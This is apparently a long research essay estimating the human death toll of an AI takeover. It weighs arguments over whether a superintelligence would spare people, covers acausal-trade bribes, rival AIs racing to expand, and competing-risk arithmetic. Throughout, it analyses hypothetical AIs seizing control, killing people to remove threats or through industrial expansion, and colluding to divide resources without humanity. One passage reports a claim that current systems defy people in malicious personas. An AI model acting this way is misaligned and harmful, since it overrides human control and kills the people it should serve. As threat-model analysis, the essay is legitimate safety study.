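The real warming would probably be greater, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Climate scientists expect doubled carbon dioxide to warm the Earth by about 3°C with feedbacks, compared with 1.2°C without them. Forethought's researchers think energy use could grow 1,000 to 10,000 times. A 10,000-fold increase would bring the average temperature close to the boiling point of water, so Greenblatt means "boiling oceans" literally. Long before that, crops would fail in the heat and people would starve.

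Balbi and Lingam focus mostly on civilisations whose energy use grows by about 1% a year, which could make their planets uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. If AI industry started at humanity's current energy use and doubled it every year, it would reach the same level in 14 years. If it started at 1% of humanity's current use, it would need about seven more years.

Solar power would produce less extra heat, because most of the sunlight that panels absorb would have warmed the Earth anyway. Panels add heat mainly by being darker than what they cover. If they reflect 10% of sunlight and the Earth as a whole reflects 30%, the extra heat is about 22% of the power the panels absorb. But today's panels turn only about a fifth of that absorbed power into electricity, which cancels much of the advantage.

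Supplying 100 times today's energy with such panels would also take up about 55 million square kilometres, more than a third of the world's land and more than all its farmland and pasture. An AI system could use deserts, oceans or orbit first, but it would have no reason to leave good farmland until last if it didn't care about farmers.

In a speculative essay, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) predict that AI-run industry would at first save energy by cutting waste, then grow until it produced more heat than the Earth could shed. Their example is an industry ten times as large as today's human-run economy. That looks too small to overheat the Earth if energy use grows in step with production, since ten times today's energy use would warm the planet by only about 0.1°C. They also propose moving data centres into orbit to keep their heat away from the Earth, though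 these would need radiators several square kilometres in size, because a vacuum insulates well.

Pollution could do as much damage as heat. The powerful greenhouse gases released on purpose in RAND's extinction scenario could also escape by accident. Chip factories, smelters and electrical equipment already leak some of them, perhaps tens of thousands of tonnes a year in total. If industry grew a thousandfold and leaked at the same rate, it could release the scenario's few hundred million tonnes in about a decade. An AI trying to keep the planet habitable could easily use other chemicals or seal the leaks.

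### Why an indifferent AI would not leave people alone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people would kill them for two reasons. The first is resources. The AI could harvest the energy in living things in addition to the Sun's, so the Earth's small size offers no protection. Even if the AI left the biosphere alone, the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and says many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them.

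The second reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares thinks it would be easier to get rid of them than to watch them forever.

Neither reason is strong if the AI has even a slight wish to keep people alive. Soares recalls that burning the biosphere would give a one-off energy gain equal to about ten days of the sunlight that falls on it, which Christiano calls a rounding error. On safety, one of Soares's readers pointed out that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human using a tiny fraction of its resources. Another suggested that it could destroy human technology and leave people alive, since eight billion humans without it would not build a rival any time soon. But most people can't live without that technology, so destroying it could kill billions.

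Christiano and Greenblatt largely accept Soares's argument for a completely indifferent AI. They doubt that a real one would be so indifferent.

### The price of sparing people

Greenblatt and Christiano think the main disadvantage to an AI of sparing people would be delay. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes how an AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano also guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year.

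A month matters to an AI that wants to settle the universe because distant galaxies are moving out of reach. A probe leaving today could eventually reach galaxies that are now at most about 16 billion light years away, and each year of delay reduces that limit by about one light year. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, the reachable volume shrinks by 3 parts in 16 billion a year, or about one part in 5 billion. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 64 billion, which fits Greenblatt's guess of well under a billionth.

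People often spend more than a trillionth of their resources on things they barely care about. Christiano notes that this fraction of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that societies spend far more on protecting the environment, respecting gods that most people don't believe in, and treating fictional characters well. If an AI can spare people with so small a share of its resources, very weak preferences will determine whether it does.

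Yudkowsky replies that an AI wouldn't spare people just because it could do so with a tiny share of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he calculates that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. That is the same share as $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Selling things to the AI wouldn't help either, he argues, unless people could use their sunlight to produce more of what it wanted than it could produce itself.

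He is right about that, but he is arguing against the claim that people would be safe simply because the solar system is big. Christiano and Greenblatt don't claim this. In their argument, the AI spares people because it cares slightly about them or because someone compensates it.

### Is a slight preference enough?

A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that you can care slightly about something and still spend nothing on it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches instead of setting aside 1% for apples.

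The objection depends on how the amount an AI would give up to keep people alive changes with its wealth. For example, two AI systems could each stand to gain a billion galaxies but have to give up one of them to spare humanity. The first is willing to give up a billionth of whatever it owns, so it spares people. The second would give up at most a thousandth of a galaxy, however rich it gets, so it doesn't. Both would choose a world with people over an otherwise identical world without them, and someone who asked them about that choice might not be able to tell them apart.

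Greenblatt answers that he means the first kind of caring, and that people show it all the time. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain an additional galaxy. His critics accept that this is true of humans but doubt that it fits an AI trained to pursue goals effectively. One thought that an AI that ignored such enormous differences in scale would be bad at many other tasks. Greenblatt considers it plausible, though far from certain, that a superintelligence would have such preferences.

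A weak preference for sparing people might also fail to protect them if a plan involves many decisions. Suppose an AI picks the option that is kinder to people in one out of ten decisions. If sparing humanity required the kinder option in ten independent decisions in a row, the chance of humanity being spared would be one in ten billion. An AI that committed early to sparing humanity would avoid this problem.

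Soares has a different worry, that an AI might care about something *like* people. He notes that humans trying to preserve nature might still change it deeply, for instance to stop wild animals from suffering. An AI that liked humanity could similarly replace it with an improved version. His essay *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness consists of many particular details, which a very different mind would probably fill in differently, producing something people wouldn't recognise as kind. One of Greenblatt's readers suggested that an AI might settle for a crude imitation, much as a plush toy can satisfy a child who wants a pet.

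Greenblatt thinks that respect for what existing beings want is a fairly natural kind of caring. He expects that humans who met aliens wouldn't replace them with computers against their will. A critic responded with the example of a planet of aliens who are determined to turn themselves, including their children, into paperclips. Many humans would probably want to stop them by force. This is a good counterexample to the idea that humans simply respect other beings' wishes, although the humans would be interfering to keep the aliens alive.

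An AI's small preferences also compete with one another. If it spends a billionth of its resources on each thing it slightly likes, a billion such things use up everything. Satisfying some of these preferences might require the Earth itself. An AI that retained traces of its training might want to turn the planet into a giant data centre, make it beautiful by some strange standard, or fill it with a different kind of intelligent life. If it cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people, protecting them all would take much more of its resources.

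Greenblatt answers that an AI could move people somewhere else and still do what it liked with the Earth. An AI is also unlikely to overlook humans, since they built it and wrote much of what it learned from. But that prominence also makes the AI more likely to have odd ideas about what to do with them.

None of this can be tested on a superintelligence, and people disagree about how much we can learn from today's systems. Some readers of Soares's essay took the apparent kindness of language models as evidence that later systems would care about people. Soares replied that being able to predict how a caring person would write is not much evidence of caring. He also thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

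The strongest argument for Christiano and Greenblatt's position is that humans, the only highly intelligent beings anyone has observed, have many small, untidy preferences of this kind. That makes it hard to be nearly certain that an AI would have none. It gives much less support to Greenblatt's original estimate that a sufficient motive is 85% likely, because most of that figure comes from his belief that someone might reward the AI for sparing people.

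### When cheap mercy fails

Even an AI that wanted to spare people might not do it, and Greenblatt gives three reasons.

A month's delay is a tiny loss only for an AI that values the distant future almost as much as the present. If an AI discounted the future by 10% a year, it would lose nearly 1% of everything it hoped to gain by waiting a month, roughly 8 million times the billionth in Greenblatt's estimate.

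Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Suppose two equally large AI systems are racing to expand, and each doubles its industry every month. If one pauses for a month to save people, its rival becomes twice as large, and the paused system's share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. If they double every week, a four-week pause leaves the rival 16 times as large, and the paused system's share falls to about 6%. A system can therefore be ruined by pausing alone, even if the delay barely affects AI systems as a whole.

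Both systems would keep their shares if they paused together, so they have a good reason to make a deal. Each would need a way to check that the other had stopped. They might be much better at this than human governments, perhaps because they could inspect each other's code. But they could reach a deal that left people out. One of Soares's readers thought this was the likely outcome, with the systems dividing up the universe and forgetting to include humanity in the negotiations.

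Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the danger from such fights mostly disappears. He is still pessimistic, because he predicts that the winning AI wouldn't care about people. Christiano worries instead that several AIs might each care a little about people and still kill everyone.

An AI might let the survivors die by mistake, because it never got round to saving them. Human organisations are bad at looking after tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even ones that take few resources, because somebody has to notice the problem and make a plan. Greenblatt thinks a superintelligence is unlikely to fail like this, since planning a vast industrial expansion already requires tracking many details. But it would have to get the timing right at the first attempt, because few people would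 be left to save if it noticed the problem a year after the harvests failed.

### Could someone else pay for humanity's survival?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if it expected a reward. In the simplest version, an AI that expected to meet aliens one day might preserve some humans, or recordings of their brains, in case the aliens wanted to buy them. Soares finds the sale of recordings plausible, but he doesn't think this is what people mean when they ask whether an AI would leave them alone.

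In a stranger version, called acausal trade, two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity builds a safe superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it should simulate many civilisations that are about to build AI. Whenever an AI takes over one of the simulated worlds and spares its people, the simulators should give it ten real planets. An AI that took over the real world couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it might spare people in the hope of a reward.

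If the AI thinks there is a probability *p* that it is in such a simulation, sparing people gains it ten planets with probability *p* and costs it one planet, the Earth, with probability 1 − *p*. It should spare them if

10 × *p* > 1 − *p*

which means that *p* must be more than one in eleven, or about 9%. The AI would have to bind itself to the deal before it became clever enough to find out whether its world was real.

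Ten planets looks like far too small a reward if delay is the AI's main loss. With a few billion galaxies in reach, an AI would lose the equivalent of billions of stars from even a month's delay. But the simulators could offer more. If *p* were 10%, each reward would have to be a little over nine times what the AI would lose from the delay, which is still well under a billionth of the reachable universe. The simulators would have to give many rewards if they ran many simulations, so the total could be much larger.

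Soares raises several objections, which Matolcsi sets out and tries to answer:

- Humanity's failure may already be almost certain. If success depended on winning 75 coin tosses in a row, the few versions of humanity that succeeded couldn't afford to save even one star for the rest. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are anywhere near so bad, and argues that the AI should also consider histories that diverged from ours 200 years ago.
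- The successful humans wouldn't know what a distant AI wanted, since one might like paperclips and another gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that they could let each simulated AI use its planets as it liked.
- They might prefer to spend their resources on something else. Matolcsi says that he would pay, and that only a few people would need to agree with him.

An AI would also have to consider other possible simulators who might reward it for something different. One of Greenblatt's readers compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God, which is weaker if there are several possible gods with conflicting demands. Some buyers might prefer frozen humans to living ones, or want them for a zoo. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death.

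In the discussion under his notes, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough about people for their own sake at only about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give it enough incentive to spare them at about 75%, subject to some conditions. If the trade arguments fail completely, the chance that an AI has no sufficient motive to spare people rises from the 15% in his original estimate to about 65%. Someone who accepts the rest of his reasoning but finds these arguments too strange to rely on should therefore expect many more deaths than he does.

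### An AI that wants people dead

Because keeping people alive would use so few of an AI's resources, a tiny preference *against* it could also decide whether they survive. Christiano mentions that an AI might just not like humans very much. Training could produce such a dislike, or another fixation equally bad for people, because humans feature so heavily in the training data. Someone might also use the survivors as hostages and pay the AI to carry out a threat against them.

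Greenblatt treats the risk that an AI would want people dead as separate from the risk of industrial expansion, and much smaller. He expects that an AI that reflected on its goals would usually end up wanting something less specific than a particular fate for the humans alive at the time. It is also hard to see why a distant party would offer an AI anything to kill a powerless population. A third party that wanted to spare people would be less help here, because its offer would have to outweigh the AI's own wish to kill them, and shelters would only make people easier to find.

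### An open Earth, a shelter or a stored copy

An AI could keep people alive in very different conditions, and Greenblatt expects the costs to differ as well.

| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's guess at the cost |
|---|---|
| The Earth, with its climate and ecosystems | Probably less than a year's delay, and less than three at most |
| People in shelters, while industry wrecks the Earth outside | Probably less than a month's delay |
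| Scanned copies of people's brains | Perhaps a trillionth of all resources, though scanning everyone would also cause some delay |

An AI with only a very weak preference might therefore choose shelters or copies over the open Earth. Copies would help nobody unless the AI ran them, but Greenblatt thinks running them would take so few resources that almost any motive would be enough.

Yudkowsky points out that 800 gigawatts would cover the energy that eight billion human bodies use, but shelters would need more. Crops grown under lamps turn perhaps 1% of the electricity into food, so feeding everyone would take at least 80,000 gigawatts, about four times humanity's current energy use. An AI industry 1,000 times the size of today's human industry could supply that with less than half a per cent of its output. In the first years after a takeover, it would take a much larger share.

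How many people the AI saved would depend on exactly what it valued. If it cared about each living person, it would have to shelter all the survivors of the takeover. If it only wanted the human species to continue, or wanted a few specimens to sell, 10,000 people might be enough. In that case, more than 99.999% of the people alive today would be dead, even though humanity had avoided extinction.

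## How do the parts add up, and what moves the total most?

The average death toll depends mostly on how likely a takeover is to kill everyone. The number of people who starve in takeovers that leave survivors matters less, though it could still change the average by hundreds of millions of deaths.

### A person dies only once

You can't add up the shares of people who would die from weapons, hunger and AI industry. If a pathogen would kill 60% of people and a famine would kill 70%, the total isn't 130%, because the famine can only kill people who survived the pathogen. Statisticians call such causes competing risks. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* explains that an organism can die only once but is at risk from every cause until it does.

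When disasters follow one another, the way to combine them is to multiply the shares of people who survive each one:

share killed = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × (1 − *f*₃) …

Here *f*₁ is the share of people who die in the first disaster, *f*₂ is the share of the survivors who die in the next, and so on. If the first disaster kills 60% of people and the second kills 70% of the survivors, the toll is 1 − (0.4 × 0.3), or 88%.

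Health researchers use the same formula for diseases with several causes. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) lists the shares of heart disease in the European Union that come from diet, smoking, high blood pressure and other risks. The shares add up to 269%, but the formula gives a combined share of about 97%. The formula assumes that the risks are independent, which they often aren't. Plass and colleagues note that smoking and drinking occur together almost twice as often as they would by chance.

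The more people weapons kill in a takeover, the larger the share of survivors who will probably die of other causes. A nuclear war between major powers could bring down industry across the world by breaking supply chains, according to *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024). In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez reports that an expert told her some specialists expect the economy to collapse if 40% of people die or stop working, though she couldn't find a written source for this.

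Links between causes also make their deaths overlap. Suppose there is an even chance that weapons kill 40% of people and an even chance that a collapse kills 80% of whoever is left. If the two events are unrelated, the average toll is 52%. If they always happen together, the average falls to 44%, because weapons have already killed some of the people who would have starved. But the chance of the worst outcome, in which 88% of people die, doubles from 25% to 50%. Averaging the tolls of whole scenarios is therefore safer than multiplying the average shares of people who survive each cause.

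### A worked example

To average several scenarios, multiply each one's death toll by its probability and add up the results. The three scenarios below are purely illustrative.

| Scenario | Probability | Direct deaths | Indirect deaths | Total killed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Nearly bloodless takeover | 50% | 0.1% of people | 1% of survivors | 1.1% | 0.5 points |
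| B. War or pandemic, then collapse | 30% | 20% of people | 40% of survivors | 52% | 15.6 points |
| C. Extinction | 20% | Everyone | – | 100% | 20 points |

The average toll is about 36%, or 3 billion people. Direct deaths account for 26 points of it and indirect deaths for 10. (If AI industry caused the deaths in C, they would count as by-product deaths, but the total would be the same.)

If better food supplies halved the indirect share in B, from 40% to 20% of survivors, the average death toll would fall to about 31%. If 10 percentage points of probability moved from A to C, it would rise to about 46%. Each point moved adds almost a full point to the average, because it replaces a toll of 1% with one of 100%. An extra point on B's indirect share adds only about a quarter of a point, because B's probability is less than a third and 20% of people are already dead when the collapse begins.

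The famine still matters because its size is so uncertain. If the indirect share in B could be anything from 5% to 80%, the average could range from 28% to 46%.

The average also doesn't show how much the outcomes differ. If A's probability were 51%, the most likely result would be that about 1% of people died. Lowering that probability to 49% would barely change the average, but there would then be a slightly more than even chance that at least half of humanity died.

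A cause's share of the deaths also doesn't show how many lives preventing it would save. In B, weapons kill 20% of people, but stopping them would reduce the toll by only 12 points, from 52% to 40%, because the collapse would kill many of the people spared. Preventing the collapse would save the full 32% of people it kills. Ecologists call deaths that no other cause would replace "irreplaceable mortality", which *Mortality Dynamics of Spodoptera frugiperda* measures for caterpillars in maize fields.

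Greenblatt's estimate uses the same kind of weighted sum. In his notes for Redwood Research, he gives a 25% chance of extinction and supposes that about 35% of people die in the other 75% of cases. Those other cases add 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, so the expected share of people killed is 51%.

### Hardly anyone, or nearly everyone?

Scenario B requires a takeover that kills billions of people and leaves billions alive. Levin thinks such an outcome is unlikely, for four reasons.

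One reason to doubt a middle toll is that people would resist desperately if AI industry were about to boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin thinks a middle toll would also require an AI with an oddly balanced attitude. It would have to care enough about people to take over without killing them, probably at some disadvantage to itself, but not enough to mind killing billions by accident later.

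But resistance can kill many people without ending in extermination. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly one in seven, and still won. If people defeated an AI after similar losses, the deaths would come from a failed takeover. If the AI won, the survivors might no longer be a threat. Without power grids or chip factories, they could hardly build a rival AI, so the AI would gain little safety by killing them.

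Levin also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals and drug factories keep deaths down in a pandemic, but deaths can rise more than tenfold once patients overwhelm them. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then massacres can follow. Many systems do break down this way, but that doesn't imply that everyone dies. A tenfold increase turns a death toll of 1% into 10%, or 5% into 50%, and both results are in the middle of the range.

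Past genocides are a harder test, because the killers wanted to destroy a group that could barely defend itself, but a quarter to a third of the intended victims survived the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide. *The long-term health consequences of genocide* gives middle estimates of the death toll for two other genocides, 75% of Armenians in Turkey and 25% of Europe's Roma. However, opposing armies stopped several of these genocides, and after a complete AI takeover there might be nobody left to do that.

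Levin's third argument is that killing about half of humanity is a narrow target. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce an impact that kills only some of the passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board's figures support him. In *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001), it reviewed 568 accidents between 1983 and 2000:

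| Share of people on board who survived | All 568 accidents | The 26 most serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | 528 | 12 |
| Between 20% and 80% | 6 | 5 |
| Less than 20% | 34 | 9 |

Of the 71 accidents that killed anyone on board, only six had a middle outcome. Middle outcomes were more common, at almost a fifth, among the most serious accidents, which involved fire, at least one serious injury or death, and heavy damage to the aircraft. Better safety can also change the proportions. The share of accidents that were fatal fell from 12.5% in that period to 4.1% in 2001–17, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

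The bigger problem with the analogy is that everyone on an aircraft crashes together, while the world's people live in very different places. A fleet of aircraft would be a better comparison. Even if each crash killed either everyone aboard or nobody, the share of all passengers who died could range from none to all, depending on how many aircraft crashed. The single-aircraft analogy suits a disaster that affects the whole planet in much the same way, such as extreme heating. Levin makes this point himself when he says electronics could survive in many climates that would kill people.

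He adds that a superintelligence could become powerful enough to kill humanity many times over, much as nuclear arsenals grew from two bombs to tens of thousands. But a country with enough weapons to destroy every city won't necessarily use them all, and the nuclear powers have had huge arsenals for decades without doing so.

Finally, Levin doubts that a rogue AI would behave rationally. He says that when today's systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona, and he thinks a future system might try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. This is a reason to expect more attempts at mass killing, but irrational attackers also make mistakes. RAND's researchers found that extinction would require an AI to control many physical systems and go on killing after society collapsed, so an AI that destroyed its own power supply halfway through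 would leave survivors.

Famine is the best reason to take middle death tolls seriously because, unlike a steadily heating planet, it partly limits itself. As people die, the same harvest can feed a larger share of the survivors. A harvest large enough for 60% of humanity could still support almost 5 billion people after the others had starved, as long as the survivors kept farming and didn't destroy the crops while fighting over them.

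The damage would also be uneven. Moersdorf and colleagues found that if industry failed, harvests would fall much further in Europe and the Americas than in most of Africa. In the nuclear war models, the share of people without food ranges from 4% to 80%.

Greenblatt is less worried about nuclear famine. In the discussion under his notes for Redwood Research, he guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than 25% of people, and he sees no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more than the bombs. He adds that the war would happen during a period of very rapid AI progress, with unclear effects on the death toll. New technology might help feed people, but only if whoever controlled it wanted to use it that way.

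Levin's view is more convincing over longer periods. A famine could kill half of humanity in two years, and AI industry could make the planet unliveable for the survivors ten years later. A middle toll is therefore quite plausible a few years after a takeover begins, but less likely to be the final toll.

This disagreement may hardly affect the average. If Levin is right and B never happens, and its 30 percentage points of probability are split equally between A and C, the average toll is still about 36%. But the chance of extinction rises from 20% to 35%, and indirect deaths account for less than one percentage point of the average toll, down from 10.

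### Would the survivors recover or die out?

Whether a small group of survivors recovers determines whether humanity goes extinct, but it barely changes the share of people killed. If a catastrophe killed 99.99% of people and the remaining 820,000 then died too, the share killed would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and judges how likely each is to lead to extinction within about a generation.

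| Share killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or the climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Badly damaged infrastructure and severe climate change, such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Widespread damage and a temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Maintaining enough genetic diversity takes far fewer people, perhaps 100 to 1,000. For example, the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

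Survivors would also have the food and other goods left behind by the dead, which Rodriguez expects to keep some of them alive for one to ten years, giving them time to learn to farm. Learning could be hard. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt there, while the Inuit lived in the same region without trouble. But one to two billion people already farm mainly to feed themselves, and many of them would need to learn much less.

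Rodriguez's main argument is that many separate groups would all have to die out. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45%, though she doubts that such large groups would be so fragile. With 80,000 survivors in 80 groups of 1,000, the chance is also 45%, and groups that small might be that fragile.

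The calculation assumes that each group survives or dies independently of the others. That is reasonable for a drought in one valley, but an AI that hunted survivors everywhere or overheated the planet could kill every group. If there were a 30% chance of that, the chance of extinction would be at least 30% no matter how many groups there were. Rodriguez's results therefore apply best to an AI that stops working when civilisation collapses, or one that leaves the survivors alone.

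Her optimism that humanity would avoid extinction is also compatible with an enormous indirect death toll. She thinks civilisation would probably keep going in some places after half of humanity died. But if it did collapse everywhere, she expects several tens of millions of people to survive indefinitely. If the number of survivors fell from 4 billion to 50 million, almost 99% of them would have died. Her figure is deliberately cautious, and estimates of harvests without industry suggest that farms could feed far more people.

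Rebuilding industry would take much longer than restoring the population. Jehn (2024) estimates from past collapses and the slow spread of early farming that each major step back up would take about 500 to 2,000 years. In a separate draft, Rodriguez guesses that people who had fallen back to hunting and gathering would need 100 to 3,700 years to regain modern technology, or up to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She puts the chance of eventual recovery at 97% to 99.99% in the draft, but warns that it is out of date. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for millennia.

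These estimates assume that nobody stops people from rebuilding. An AI that stayed in power might let the population recover but would have little reason to let people build new computers.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The table below ranks seven assumptions by their likely effect on the total. The baseline uses Greenblatt's inputs, in which the takeover itself kills 25% of people on average, AI industry kills 30%, and an active wish to kill accounts for 7%, giving a total of about 51%. Each row changes only one of these inputs, and the ranges are illustrative. The two rows without numbers are ranked by judgement.

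| Assumption | Lower toll | Higher toll | Total share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Concern for people | AI industry kills 5% on average | AI industry kills 85% | 34% to 90% |
| 2. Strength of the AI | The takeover itself kills nobody | The takeover itself kills 60% | 35% to 74% |
| 3. Number of rival AIs | A slight wish to spare people fails 5% of the time | It fails 50% of the time | About 45% to 72% |
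| 4. Time window | The count stops before AI industry expands | The count covers a lifetime | 30% to 51% |
| 5. Need for human workers | AI systems rely on people for years | Robots can already do everything | Mostly affects when people die |
| 6. Speed | A quick takeover leaves services running | A hurried AI uses violence | Could go either way |
| 7. Preparedness | Preparation prevents half of the deaths in the takeover | It prevents none | 43% to 51% |

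An AI's concern for people affects the total most, partly because only that concern, or a reward from someone else for keeping people alive, would protect them from an AI industry that doesn't need them. Greenblatt thinks a tiny amount of concern could save people from industrial expansion but would do little to reduce killing during the takeover. He gives perhaps a 30% chance that an AI would care enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive, which might reduce deaths from all three causes. How much an AI would care is also the assumption with the least evidence behind it.

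A stronger AI has less need to kill, so strength normally lowers the death toll of the takeover itself. But an extremely strong AI with no concern for people could take over without bloodshed and then kill everyone as its industry grew, so the first two rows need to be read together.

Rival AIs can increase deaths during the takeover and afterwards. The table includes only their race to expand industry, so it probably understates how many deaths their rivalry would add.

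Counting deaths over a different time window can change the answer by 20 points, even if the facts about AI stay the same.

An AI would stop needing human workers once robots could replace them, so over a lifetime its need for workers may only delay the deaths. That need would make a lasting difference if people used the delay to regain control, or if the AI killed too many workers by mistake and stopped running.

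The effect of speed on the death toll is the hardest to judge. A takeover that lasts a week might leave farms and power stations untouched, while a struggle that lasts two years could close ports long enough to cause a famine. But an AI in a hurry is more likely to use violence, and if industry doubles in size every few weeks, there is little time to move people to safety.

Preparedness comes last because it helps only when food, medicine or shelter would save lives. It is also the only one of the seven that governments could improve without understanding the goals of advanced AI systems.

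### Does the number matter for decisions?

Greenblatt and Levin disagree about the toll but agree that the answer should change few decisions. Greenblatt thinks so because a takeover would leave people without control of their future even if everyone survived, and he expects that future to be much worse. Counting only deaths leads to the same conclusion. Lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would save about 20 million lives on average if takeovers killed 25% of people, and about 74 million if they killed 90%. Saving either number of lives would justify a very large effort. One reader of Greenblatt's notes concluded that believing his estimates wouldn't change the best strategy, because even optimistic assumptions left an unacceptable risk.

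For some people, the chance of extinction matters more than the average toll. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that losing all future generations would be a much greater tragedy than the deaths of even 99% of people alive. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* cites this view as a reason to study recovery. But if the survivors could never regain control, much of what Parfit wanted to protect might be lost anyway, so his argument is also a reason to concentrate on preventing takeovers, whatever the death toll.

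The split between direct and indirect deaths matters more than the total when people are deciding whether to prepare for a takeover as well as trying to prevent one. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10% and the three illustrative scenarios are right. Halving indirect deaths in B would then save about 39 million lives on average, as many as lowering the chance of a takeover from 10% to 8.7%. If Levin is right that B is very unlikely, halving indirect deaths would save fewer than 3 million. The average toll is 36% in both cases, so people can't tell from the total that preparation would save over ten times as many lives in the first.

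In *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (2021), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues calculated a 50–88% probability that spending about $40 million on plans for a loss of industry would do more good per dollar than research on AI safety. They found a stronger case for spending at least some of that money immediately, which they could overturn only by making four assumptions very pessimistic at once in one model and seven in the other.

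Denkenberger's organisation works on such plans, so it has an interest in the answer. One of the models also relies partly on a poll of people at an effective altruism conference, and the comparison is five years old, which is a long time in AI. The result applies only to the first few tens of millions of dollars. In a draft of the paper, Denkenberger and colleagues say that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total.

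The case for that first spending doesn't depend on how likely a takeover is, because food reserves, spare transformers and plans for farming without fuel would also save lives after a nuclear war, a severe solar storm or a cyberattack by people. They would be of little use against an AI trying to kill everyone, but they could save many people if an AI caused a famine by accident, or if people had to switch off the power to stop an AI.
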